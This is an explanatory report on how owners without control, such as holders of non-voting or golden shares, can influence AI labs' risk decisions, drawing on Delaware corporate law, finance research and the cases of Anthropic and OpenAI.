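# Non-voting shares, golden shares and vesting payouts as tools for safety-minded owners of AI labs

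## What does a share give its holder, and what counts as control?

Non-voting shares, golden shares and vesting payouts are legal tools for dividing the ownership of a company. A non-voting share pays its holder but gives no vote. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, often without paying anything. A vesting payout reaches its recipient only after time has passed or the company has met a target. Founders have long used such tools to raise money without losing control of a company, and governments have used them to keep some influence over industries they privatised.

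Some owners of AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold their stakes partly to reduce the risks those models create. These safety-minded owners may be people, funds, trusts or foundations. They care most about a lab's risk decisions, which are its choices to train, release, restrict or pause a model, or to change its own safety rules. Few of them have control, meaning the power to choose most of the board or to decide general shareholder votes alone. It is an open question whether they can affect risk decisions without control, and much of the evidence comes from two companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, finished restructuring in October 2025 as a for-profit company under a foundation. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, announced on November 20 that it had closed its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 each.

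### A bundle of rights

A share gives its holder several rights, which a company can separate. The economic rights are claims on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale or liquidation. A share can also carry votes, access to information about the company, the right to sue its directors, and the right to sell the share. Ordinary shares in a listed company normally carry all of these rights.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. The Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019) gives each share one vote by default, which a company's charter can change. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows classes of shares with full votes, limited votes or none, along with whatever special rights and restrictions the charter sets out. Those rights can depend on outside events, including "a determination or action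 by any person or body", so a lab could probably issue a share that gains a vote only when an independent tester reports that a model is dangerous.

Delaware's courts have let companies use this freedom. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a shareholder's challenge to a single share in the grocery chain Giant Food that carried voting power but no dividends, and no claim in a liquidation beyond its par value. In *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld a dating company's share structure, which gives each share ten votes when held by the founder or the investment firm Blackstone and one vote when held by anyone else. The judge observed that a company which also issues non-voting stock can keep its insiders in control however little of the company they own.

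Shareholders can also sue without having a vote. Holders of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap sued the companies, demanding a separate vote on changes to the companies' charters. The Delaware Supreme Court (2024) ruled against them because of how it read the statute, not because they lacked votes.

### From a vote to a training run

Voting is the right that people most associate with control, but it affects a lab's models only indirectly. Shareholders elect directors. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, and it normally appoints the chief executive and other officers. The officers run the lab through its research and safety teams. A shareholder who objects to a training run therefore has to change the directors, who have to overrule or replace the executives, who have to give the teams new orders. Directors are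 usually elected once a year, so a training run can start and finish between two shareholder meetings.

Labs also make many risk decisions well before they release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. By the time the public hears of a model, staff may already have decided to train it, test it in a sealed environment and use it inside the company.

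Few of these decisions have to go back to the board. One example is Anthropic's written safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the February 2026 version required the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, to approve a risk report only when the decision to go ahead rested partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's own models add to what already exists. Williams and Freund suggested that the company also require board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. In April, Anthropic (2026) revised the policy to let the trust request outside review of risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings.

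The trust holds those extra powers under a policy that the company revises often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version in less than five months. A right in the charter is harder to remove, because under the statute at issue in the Fox and Snap case, a company cannot adversely change the powers of a class of shareholders without a separate vote of that class.

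Votes, vetoes and board seats are formal means of control. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss treats informal control as equally important. Whoever supplies a lab's money, computing power or knowledge can significantly influence its directors, even those whose only loyalty is to the public, because directors may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

### The instruments

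A non-voting share has economic rights and no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic that become voting shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A super-voting share carries several votes, commonly ten. A company with two or more share classes that differ in voting power has a dual-class structure, and its founders usually hold the class with more votes per share.

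A director-election right lets the holders of one class of shares appoint and remove a set number of directors. Delaware law also allows a charter to give those directors more votes than their colleagues, so a single director could outvote the rest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic's board comes from a director-election right attached to one share with no economic rights.

A golden share, often a single share, lets its holder veto specified decisions whatever the other owners want. A government that privatises a company might keep one to block a foreign takeover. A consent right has a similar effect but doesn't require a special share. The company agrees, in its charter or a contract, not to take a specified step without the holder's approval. Startup investors often ask for consent rights over a sale of the company or an issue of new stock.

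A restricted share limits its holder's right to sell it, vote it or keep it for good, often until the share vests. A share or payout vests when the holder gains full ownership of it, because a date has arrived or the company has met a target. A vesting payout is a reward in cash or stock that is subject to such conditions. An executive who leaves early or misses the target usually forfeits whatever has not yet vested.

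### What a public benefit corporation asks of its directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, states that the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

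The duty is easy to satisfy, because a director's decision need only be informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that reads an alarming test result, discusses it and releases the model for some plausible reason would very likely meet the duty. A board that never asked for the result would be more likely to breach it, because its decision was not informed.

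Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Directors owe members of the public no duty on account of any interest those people have in the public benefit, even if a model harms them. To sue, stockholders must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, a tiny fraction of the company. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so a holder of non-voting stock appears to qualify. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, though by default the board sets the standards for measuring this.

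A PBC's directors are thus free to choose caution, but the law hardly forces them to. Weiss doubts that this freedom adds much, because directors of ordinary companies can already favour safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them.

### A company of 100 shares

Suppose an unlisted lab, organised as a PBC, has 100 shares and five directors. Owner A holds 30 non-voting shares and owner B holds 10 ordinary ones. Owner C has one share that elects three of the five directors, and owner D has one share that can veto a sale of the company. Neither C's nor D's share has economic rights or any other vote. The founders own the other 58 shares, all of them ordinary.

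| Holder | Shares | Part of the profits | Part of the general vote | Directors it can choose alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A | 30 non-voting | 30.6% | none | none |
| Owner B | 10 ordinary | 10.2% | 14.7% | none |
| Owner C | 1 that elects directors | none | none | 3 of 5 |
| Owner D | 1 with a veto over a sale | none | none | none |
| Founders | 58 ordinary | 59.2% | 85.3% | 2 of 5 |

An internal test now shows that the imaginary lab's new model can break into well-defended computer systems on its own. OpenAI faced a similar situation in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. The imaginary lab's board wants to release its model as it is. The directors don't need a shareholder vote because a release is ordinary business.

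Owner A has a claim to almost a third of the profits but no vote. A can write to the directors, criticise them in public or try to sell the shares. A can also sue, since 30 shares are far more than the required 2% of the total, but would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have agreed with them. Owner B can do all of this and can also vote against the directors at the next annual meeting, but the founders will win by 58 votes to 10, and the model may have been on sale for months by then.

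Owner C can do much more with a single share. Unless the directors serve staggered terms, C needs no reason to remove the three it elected, and nobody else's vote counts. Three new directors are enough for a quorum and a majority on a board of five, so they could halt the release that day or dismiss the chief executive. C cannot give the order itself, though, and the new directors must decide for themselves, under the same duty to balance profit against the public benefit. C also has to hear about the test in time, and the right to elect directors does not by itself include a right to information. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust saw this problem. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust's original 2023 terms, which gave the trustees advance notice of certain key board actions and a broad power to request information from the company.

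Owner D can do nothing about the release, because the veto covers only a sale. The veto would matter if the founders tried to sell the lab to a less careful buyer. If the charter had also let D veto the release of a flagged model, D could have stopped it without a board seat or any money in the company.

Owner C and the founders both have control, because Owner C chooses most of the board and the founders decide every general vote. Anthropic has split control in much the same way. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and a company owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the general vote.

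### Who takes a stake without control

Safety-minded owners come in several kinds. Some are early investors, like the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Others are philanthropic funds. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price, those shares were worth about $70 billion. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI's for-profit company and appoints its directors. Employees can be safety-minded owners too, and Anthropic has created a class of stock for its staff that carries votes on a few limited matters. Governments can also be safety-minded owners, usually through a golden share.

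The trust and the foundation each choose most of a board, but most other safety-minded owners do not, often because nobody offers them the chance. Founders and investors normally control a startup between them, and founders can keep control for a very long time. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's co-founders can each give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. An outsider who wants a stake has to accept whatever shares are for sale.

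Control also brings legal duties. In Delaware, shareholders can sue a controlling shareholder for breach of fiduciary duty over a deal with the company. The controller has a defence if independent directors or disinterested shareholders approved the deal, or if the deal was fair. A charter can also transfer some of the board's powers to another person, but that person takes on the duties attached to them. A foundation that gained the final say over releases this way could therefore owe the other shareholders the duties of a director.

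Weiss distinguishes two reasons why a lab might release something dangerous. Its managers may care more about profit than safety, or they may care about safety but fail to see the problem. Outsiders with no money at stake help with the profit motive, but they may be worse than the founders at spotting problems, because they know less about the technology and hear less of what goes on inside the company. That is a good reason for them not to run a lab, but a weaker reason against their holding a veto over models that the lab's own tests have flagged, since the lab's staff have by then found the problem.

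## What can a shareholder without votes still do?

Owner A, who holds 30 non-voting shares in the imaginary lab, cannot elect a director or stop a release. A still has some legal rights in Delaware, can sell the shares, and can offer the lab more money with conditions attached. The legal rights mostly protect the value of the shares. Selling and conditional investment can change how a company behaves, but they work best on companies that struggle to raise money, and Anthropic's first public sale attracted more buyers than the company planned for.

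### A vote on changes to the class

A company can't worsen the terms of a class of non-voting shares unless the holders of a majority of those shares approve. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* gives the class this separate vote even if the charter otherwise gives it none. Anthropic, for instance, would probably need this approval to stop its non-voting shares from becoming voting shares when sold to an outsider.

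The holders can block such a change but cannot propose one, because an amendment has to begin with a board resolution. A charter can also remove the class's vote on how many of its shares the company may issue.

The courts have interpreted this protection narrowly. The charter amendments at Fox and Snap shielded officers from paying damages for carelessness. The non-voting shareholders argued that every share carries the power to vote, sell and sue, and that the amendments reduced their power to sue. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, replied that a class vote protects only the rights that a charter gives to a particular class, and that the ability to sue comes with any share. He relied on a 1942 case in which the manufacturer Dickey Clay had authorised more of a class of stock that received dividends before the common stock. Holders of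 most of the common shares opposed the plan, but the court denied them a separate vote because the plan did not change the terms of the common stock.

Many changes that matter for safety would fall outside this rule. If Anthropic proposed to weaken the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect directors, the trust would get a class vote, because that right is attached to the share it holds. The non-voting shareholders probably wouldn't get one, even if they had invested because of the trust. Changes to a lab's safety policy don't involve the charter.

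Even when holders of non-voting shares do vote as a class, safety-minded owners may be a minority. Amazon and Google, the largest holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company's Public Benefit Fund owns about 5%.

### Access to records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records even if their shares carry no votes. They often use this right to look for evidence before they sue. *Delaware Amends Section 220* (Cooley, 2025) recounts how Delaware's courts had gradually widened the right to include emails and text messages, some of them many years old. The state legislature reversed much of that on March 25, 2025. The amended law limits "books and records" to a list of formal documents, which leaves out informal email, according to *Recent Updates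 on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

The list includes the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received before they acted, and annual financial statements, according to a summary on Mondaq. The stockholder must show a proper purpose for seeing them. A court can order a company to produce other records, but the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the records are necessary and essential to that purpose, according to JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*.

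Suppose the imaginary lab's directors approved the release of the hacking model after reading a two-page summary of its test results. Owner A could probably get the summary and the minutes. But if the safety team had warned the chief executive in a chat channel and the warning never reached the board, A would struggle to get those messages. Labs leave most risk decisions to their executives, so the board's papers may contain very little about those decisions.

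A's motives could also lead a court to refuse an inspection. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to open the records of the manufacturer Honeywell to an opponent of the Vietnam War who had bought shares to stop the company from making bombs. The court considered his concern political and unrelated to his investment. A safety-minded owner of a public benefit corporation has a better argument, because the public benefit is part of the company's legal purpose. But courts can put conditions on an inspection, so an owner who found something alarming might not be free to publish it.

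### Suing the directors

A stockholder who believes that directors have harmed the company can sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company. Open Casebook notes that an ordinary derivative suit requires no minimum stake, so a single non-voting share may be enough. The plaintiff must have owned the share when the disputed events took place, and usually has to show that asking the board to sue would be pointless.

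Most charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness, so plaintiffs try to prove disloyalty or bad faith. A board can act in bad faith by making no effort to monitor a serious danger. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had apparently set up no system for monitoring food safety. A lab's directors would run a similar risk if they had no way of hearing about dangerous test results. But directors who were briefed on the lab's risk reports would have a strong defence, even if they then made a reckless choice.

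Shareholders need a minimum stake to sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, and that stake is far cheaper if the company is listed. In an unlisted lab worth $500 billion, the required 2% would cost $10 billion. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% would have cost about $30 billion, but shareholders in a listed company can instead qualify with $2 million of stock. That came to 24,097 Anthropic shares, or roughly one in every 750,000.

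Non-voting shares appear to count towards the $2 million, which section 367 of the Delaware Code measures at market value on the day of the suit. Anthropic listed only its voting shares, but its non-voting shares have the same economic rights and generally convert on a sale, so a court could reasonably value them at the listed price. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, the plaintiffs would need 22,495 shares.

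Winning is much harder, because almost any informed and disinterested decision meets the balancing duty. Owning stock in the lab does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, even though a profitable release would raise the stock's value. Unless the director has some other conflict or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether the director must pay damages. A plaintiff could therefore prove that the board got the balance wrong and collect no damages. A court might still block the decision, but the lab can release a model to millions of users long before a trial.

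A judge would also have little to measure the decision against. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's governance leaves it wide leeway in how to measure its benefit to society. In the same article, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's takeover offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because it was so far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered things besides the price. The balancing duty therefore protects a cautious board from its investors more than it helps investors punish a reckless board.

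A lab could strengthen these suits by stating in its charter that a failure to balance counts as bad faith. The law allows such a clause, which would expose directors to damages. A safety-minded investor could ask for one before investing.

### Selling as a threat

Owner A could also sell. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, a 2009 paper by the finance economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer, shows how the threat of a sale can discipline managers even if the seller has no other power over them. In their model, a large shareholder knows more than other investors about what the managers are doing. If the shareholder sells, other investors suspect bad news and the share price falls. The managers' pay depends partly on that price, so they may behave well to prevent the sale.

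Suppose a chief executive owns $50 million of stock and would earn a $1 million bonus for rushing out a faulty product. If a well-informed shareholder responded by selling, and the sale lowered the price by 4%, the executive would lose $2 million on the stock. The executive would do better to fix the product, so the threat of a sale can work even if the shareholder has no votes and never sells.

Admati and Pfleiderer also found that a large shareholder's threat to sell can have quite different effects depending on whether managers are tempted to do something harmful or to avoid something useful. Giving the shareholder more private information does not always help.

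Alex Edmans, another finance economist, reached a related result the same year in *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*. Large shareholders have good reason to study a company's long-term prospects, because they can sell if they discover a problem. Their trades bring the share price closer to the company's long-term value, so managers have less reason to chase short-term profit. A lab that spent heavily on safety might report weak earnings for a year. If a well-informed large shareholder didn't sell, other investors could infer that the lab was still sound.

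Either mechanism could still work with plenty of willing buyers, because the price changes in response to what investors learn. But both models concern behaviour that affects the company's own value, which is a problem for a safety-minded owner because a risky release may benefit shareholders while harming everyone else. If A sells because the lab is taking bigger risks with the public, other investors may conclude that it's about to make more money. The price should fall only if they also expect lawsuits, new regulation, lost customers or an accident that damages the lab itself.

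The threat to sell also depends on managers caring about the share price. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which may make them care less about a small fall in the price, although they may still want the money for their causes. An owner who learns about a lab's problems in confidence often cannot legally trade on them. The owners best placed to sell are those who can use public evidence to work out what other investors have missed.

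### What a boycott costs a company

Investors don't need private information to boycott a company. When enough of them refuse to hold its shares, the price has to fall until others will buy them. New shares then bring in less money, which increases the company's cost of capital (the return a project must offer before investors will fund it). As a result, some projects that would have gone ahead no longer do.

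The effect is tiny, according to Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. They compare a stock market in which everyone holds the same mix of shares with one in which some investors refuse to hold the shares of harmful companies. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in slides also titled *The Impact of Impact Investing*, approximate the increase in the harmful companies' cost of capital, relative to that of other companies, as:

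**MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. Berk and van Binsbergen use 6%.
- V is the harmful companies' share of the stock market's value, which they put at 27%.
- γ (gamma) is the fraction of investors' money that takes part in the boycott, about 2%.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns on harmful companies' shares and on all others. They measured 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two always move together.

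Most of the result comes from the last term. Other investors who take on the boycotted shares end up with less diversified portfolios, so they want a discount. But the boycotted shares move so closely with the rest of the market that the added risk is small, and so is the discount. With these numbers, the formula gives an increase in the required return of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A project that needed to return 10% a year would now need to return 10.0044%.

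A single lab's shares are more volatile than a quarter of the stock market and move more independently, so its remaining investors would want a larger discount. The full formula accounts for this with another factor, the variance of the boycotted shares divided by that of the market, which Berk and van Binsbergen treat as 1. The last two rows of the table apply the full formula to an imaginary lab that makes up 3% of the market and is three times as volatile as the market, so the extra factor is 9.

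| Case | Money boycotting | Part of the market boycotted | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Their narrower set of harmful companies | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| Their highest figure for boycotting money | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| Imaginary lab, small boycott | 2% | 3% | 0.60 | 2.1 basis points |
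| Imaginary lab, larger boycott | 10% | 3% | 0.60 | 11.5 basis points |

If the imaginary lab raised $100 billion, the small boycott would cost it about $21 million a year and the larger one about $115 million. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that boycotters would have to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

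Share prices support the model. Berk and van Binsbergen studied the FTSE4Good US indexes, which select companies on social and environmental grounds, and looked at companies that joined or left them between 2002 and 2021. Share prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance. The model assumes that everyone outside the boycott is ready to buy at a slightly lower price. But index funds hold fixed proportions of each company and don't buy more when its price falls, so the real effect could be somewhat larger.

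Anthropic's listing shows how easily other buyers can replace investors who decline to buy. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and sold 980 million at $83. Safety-minded investors could have turned down the extra 155 million shares, worth $12.9 billion, and Anthropic would still have sold as many as it first planned. Some well-known investors advised caution because they thought the price was too high, but the sale still grew.

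Boycotts may even backfire. Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, point out that if a boycott does push the share price down, the investors who ignore it buy cheaply and earn more. They then own a growing part of the world's wealth, and the effect on the price fades. Davies and Van Wesep also show that under standard pay schemes a boycott can give executives a reason to do more harm.

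The sale can also give an outside buyer a vote that the seller never had, because Anthropic's non-voting shares generally convert to voting shares when sold. The buyer probably cares less about safety than someone who sold for safety's sake. For now, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote limits the harm these new votes can do.

### Leaving or voting

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, if most investors care at least slightly about the people a company harms, a shareholder vote leads to the best outcome for society, but selling does not.

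Voting does more good than selling unless most shareholders are purely selfish, because a vote for safety costs each shareholder very little. Suppose a safety measure would cost a lab $1 billion and spare the public $3 billion of harm. An investor who owns a millionth of the lab would lose $1,000. If she cares about strangers' losses even a thousandth as much as her own, she values the measure at $3 million and votes for it. If she sells instead, the shares pass to someone who cares less, and the lab carries on as before. If most shareholders are purely selfish, they would vote the measure down, whereas selling would at least make harm a little more expensive for the lab.

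Owner A is left with the weaker of the two methods, and willing buyers make it weaker still. But a vote would also help less than the model suggests, because labs don't ask shareholders to approve training runs, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote everyone else on general matters, however much the public shareholders care about safety.

### Money with conditions

A safety-minded investor can also make its funding conditional on the lab changing its behaviour. Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp analysed such offers in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, first circulated in 2020. They found that a fund can persuade a company to reduce the harm it does, even when profit-seeking investors have plenty of money to offer. But the fund must accept a lower return and care about the harm whether or not it owns part of the company. A fund that only wants to keep its own portfolio clean has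 no reason to pay a harmful company to improve.

Suppose a three-month delay to a new model would cost a lab $1 billion in profit. A fund offers to buy $10 billion of shares at the market price if the lab agrees to wait. The lab refuses because other investors will give it the same $10 billion without conditions. If the fund offers $11 billion for the same shares, the lab breaks even on the delay and might accept. Only the extra $1 billion, which is effectively a gift, gives the lab a reason to wait. The fund would also need to pay in stages or have a contract it could enforce after paying.

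A company with few other sources of money is easier to persuade. *A model of strategic sustainable investment* (2024) describes a company that cares only about its finances but cuts its emissions to attract investors who want lower emissions. It has to make cuts for some time before those investors fund it. If commercial investors can fund the company too, it has less reason to cut emissions.

Investors in the industry often attach conditions to their money, but these are usually commercial. Zinner reports, for instance, that the chipmaker AMD tied a promised investment in Anthropic to the delivery of AMD's chips. Investors could write safety conditions into the same kind of contract.

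Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that socially minded investors fund money-losing projects that nobody else would support. At an AI lab, such a project might be safety research with no commercial use or a long period of outside testing. A donor could fund either with a grant, without owning any shares.

### When an owner without votes would matter more

Owners without votes would have more influence if labs were short of money. Anthropic raised $124 million in its 2021 round, about a thousandth of the roughly $117 billion it expects to keep from its recent share sales, so an investor who insisted on a safety condition then would have been much harder to replace than one who did so now. Money could become scarce again. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion before it listed, but by Zinner's account it has committed to spend about $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all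 of it on computing power and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from the end of September. If revenue fell short later, Anthropic would need its investors more than it does today.

Most of that leverage would probably go to investors who want profit, because they have most of the money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a standard criticism that labs with a public mission will put profit first because they need to raise funds. A shortage of capital would therefore help safety-minded owners only if they had enough money ready to replace the profit-seeking investors.

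An exit would also matter more if people learned something new from it. An investor known for its technical knowledge could sell its shares and publish its reasons, using only information it was free to share. Large customers, insurers and regulators might act on the warning even if the share price hardly moved. This would work only once for each investor, and only if the investor was known for selling on the evidence. People would learn little from a sale by a fund that had always opposed AI development.

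Employees might be the most receptive audience. A lab can replace one buyer of its shares with another in seconds, but it cannot easily replace its best researchers. If they cared who owned the lab, losing a respected owner could make hiring harder, and the lab might accept conditions to keep that owner. However, employees who own a lot of stock gain from a profitable release, and Fried and Reiter cite concerns that they will care more about profit than about the mission. Some employees do leave over how a lab is run. Fried and Reiter write that after OpenAI's board failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left and started ventures that could compete with OpenAI. But they were reacting to a fight over who ran the company, and a change among its non-voting shareholders would probably trouble them much less.

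## How much influence have investors without votes had over AI labs?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic and cannot vote for any of its directors. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values Amazon's 14.6% at about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% at about $147 billion. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it, so they could influence it without using their shares. Safety-minded investors have usually had much smaller stakes and some acquaintance with the founders.

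There is little public evidence that any investor without votes has changed an AI lab's decisions about risk. Such investors may learn what a lab is doing or advise its leaders, but neither does much for safety unless it changes those decisions.

### What the contracts add

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes the money whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Spread evenly, the two commitments come to about $7 billion a quarter.

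Bills of that size give a lab a reason to keep selling. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them, because revenue had grown faster than the costs. A long pause in releases could push that share up again, since the costs would continue while customers moved to competitors' newer models.

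Google's financing also rewards growth. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that these milestones are revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the contracts it published. Google has since paid part of the money early, and Zinner puts the amount still on offer at $10 billion. If Anthropic held back a model and missed a target, it could lose access to some of that money even if no one at Google had objected to the delay.

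Lenders can also set penalties. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover rent on its equipment. Rijo reports that the interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% on loans made during a "Breach Period" under the contract.

Other terms limit the investors. Before the listing, Google's contract capped its stake at 15%, according to Fortune. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it can convert them only while it owns 12% or less. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the listing.

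The cloud companies also control a major sales channel. According to Lichtenberg, customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts brought in roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and may put their own need for computing power ahead of Anthropic's. A supplier could slow a training run more effectively than any shareholder by delaying a delivery of chips. But Zinner points out that the existence of the suppliers' contract rights does not show that they have ever used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

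### What two regulators found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to supply information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC staff's report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with the lab or advise it, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff wrote that these rights varied in how much companies had used them and in how much they could affect a lab's daily operations. The published report often leaves out names, so it is not always clear which company held which right.

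The cloud companies' access to their partners was more extensive than their advisory role. At least one received weekly revenue figures from its partner, and at least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other. Some cloud companies could also see how their partners developed and tested models. Much of this would help a safety-minded investor judge a lab's risks, but the cloud companies mostly wanted it to plan data centres, improve their products and develop competing models.

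The terms of at least one partnership effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. The purpose was evidently commercial, but such a term might make it harder for a lab to try out a risky model on a few of its own customers first.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether Google or Amazon had "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under British merger law. An investor has it if they can materially affect how a company runs its business, including its strategy, even without votes.

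The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. A side letter (a private agreement made alongside an investment) entitled it to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might conflict with Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors.

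The most useful evidence came from the companies' internal documents. The CMA found frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and nothing suggested that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. The computing, distribution and funding agreements also did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent before taking a particular course of action.

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Its *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and that the two companies together did not supply 25% of any relevant British market, so the CMA had no power to review the deal. It did note that consultation rights like Amazon's could contribute to material influence in some circumstances. The CMA's summary of the decision also describes Amazon's right to hear first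 about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. That right could matter a great deal in a takeover, but it gives Amazon no say over whether Anthropic releases a model.

These findings are good evidence that Google was not directing Anthropic's business in 2024. They are weaker evidence about risk decisions, because the CMA was looking for influence over commercial policy. Google's investment has also grown, from the $2.55 billion publicly reported when the FTC published its study to about $33 billion now, by Lichtenberg's figures. But Anthropic has added suppliers and investors since then, which makes it less dependent on any one of them.

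### Jaan Tallinn at DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, a London AI lab, and served as one of its directors. This gave him better access than most minority investors have and a formal place to give advice, but he lost both when Google bought the lab in 2014. Press reports at the time credited DeepMind's founders, not its investors, with asking Google to set up an ethics board as part of the deal.

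Tallinn then led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists him among the company's notable investors. He supplied only part of the money in that round, and later rounds have diluted the stake he bought.

Tallinn had hoped to steer AI companies towards safety from the inside, but the headline of a 2023 Semafor interview reported that he thought he had failed. He praised Anthropic for focusing on safety more than its competitors did, but wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be building such dangerous technology. Investors have more reason to exaggerate their influence than to play it down, which makes his pessimism more credible. However, he can't know what either lab would have done with different investors.

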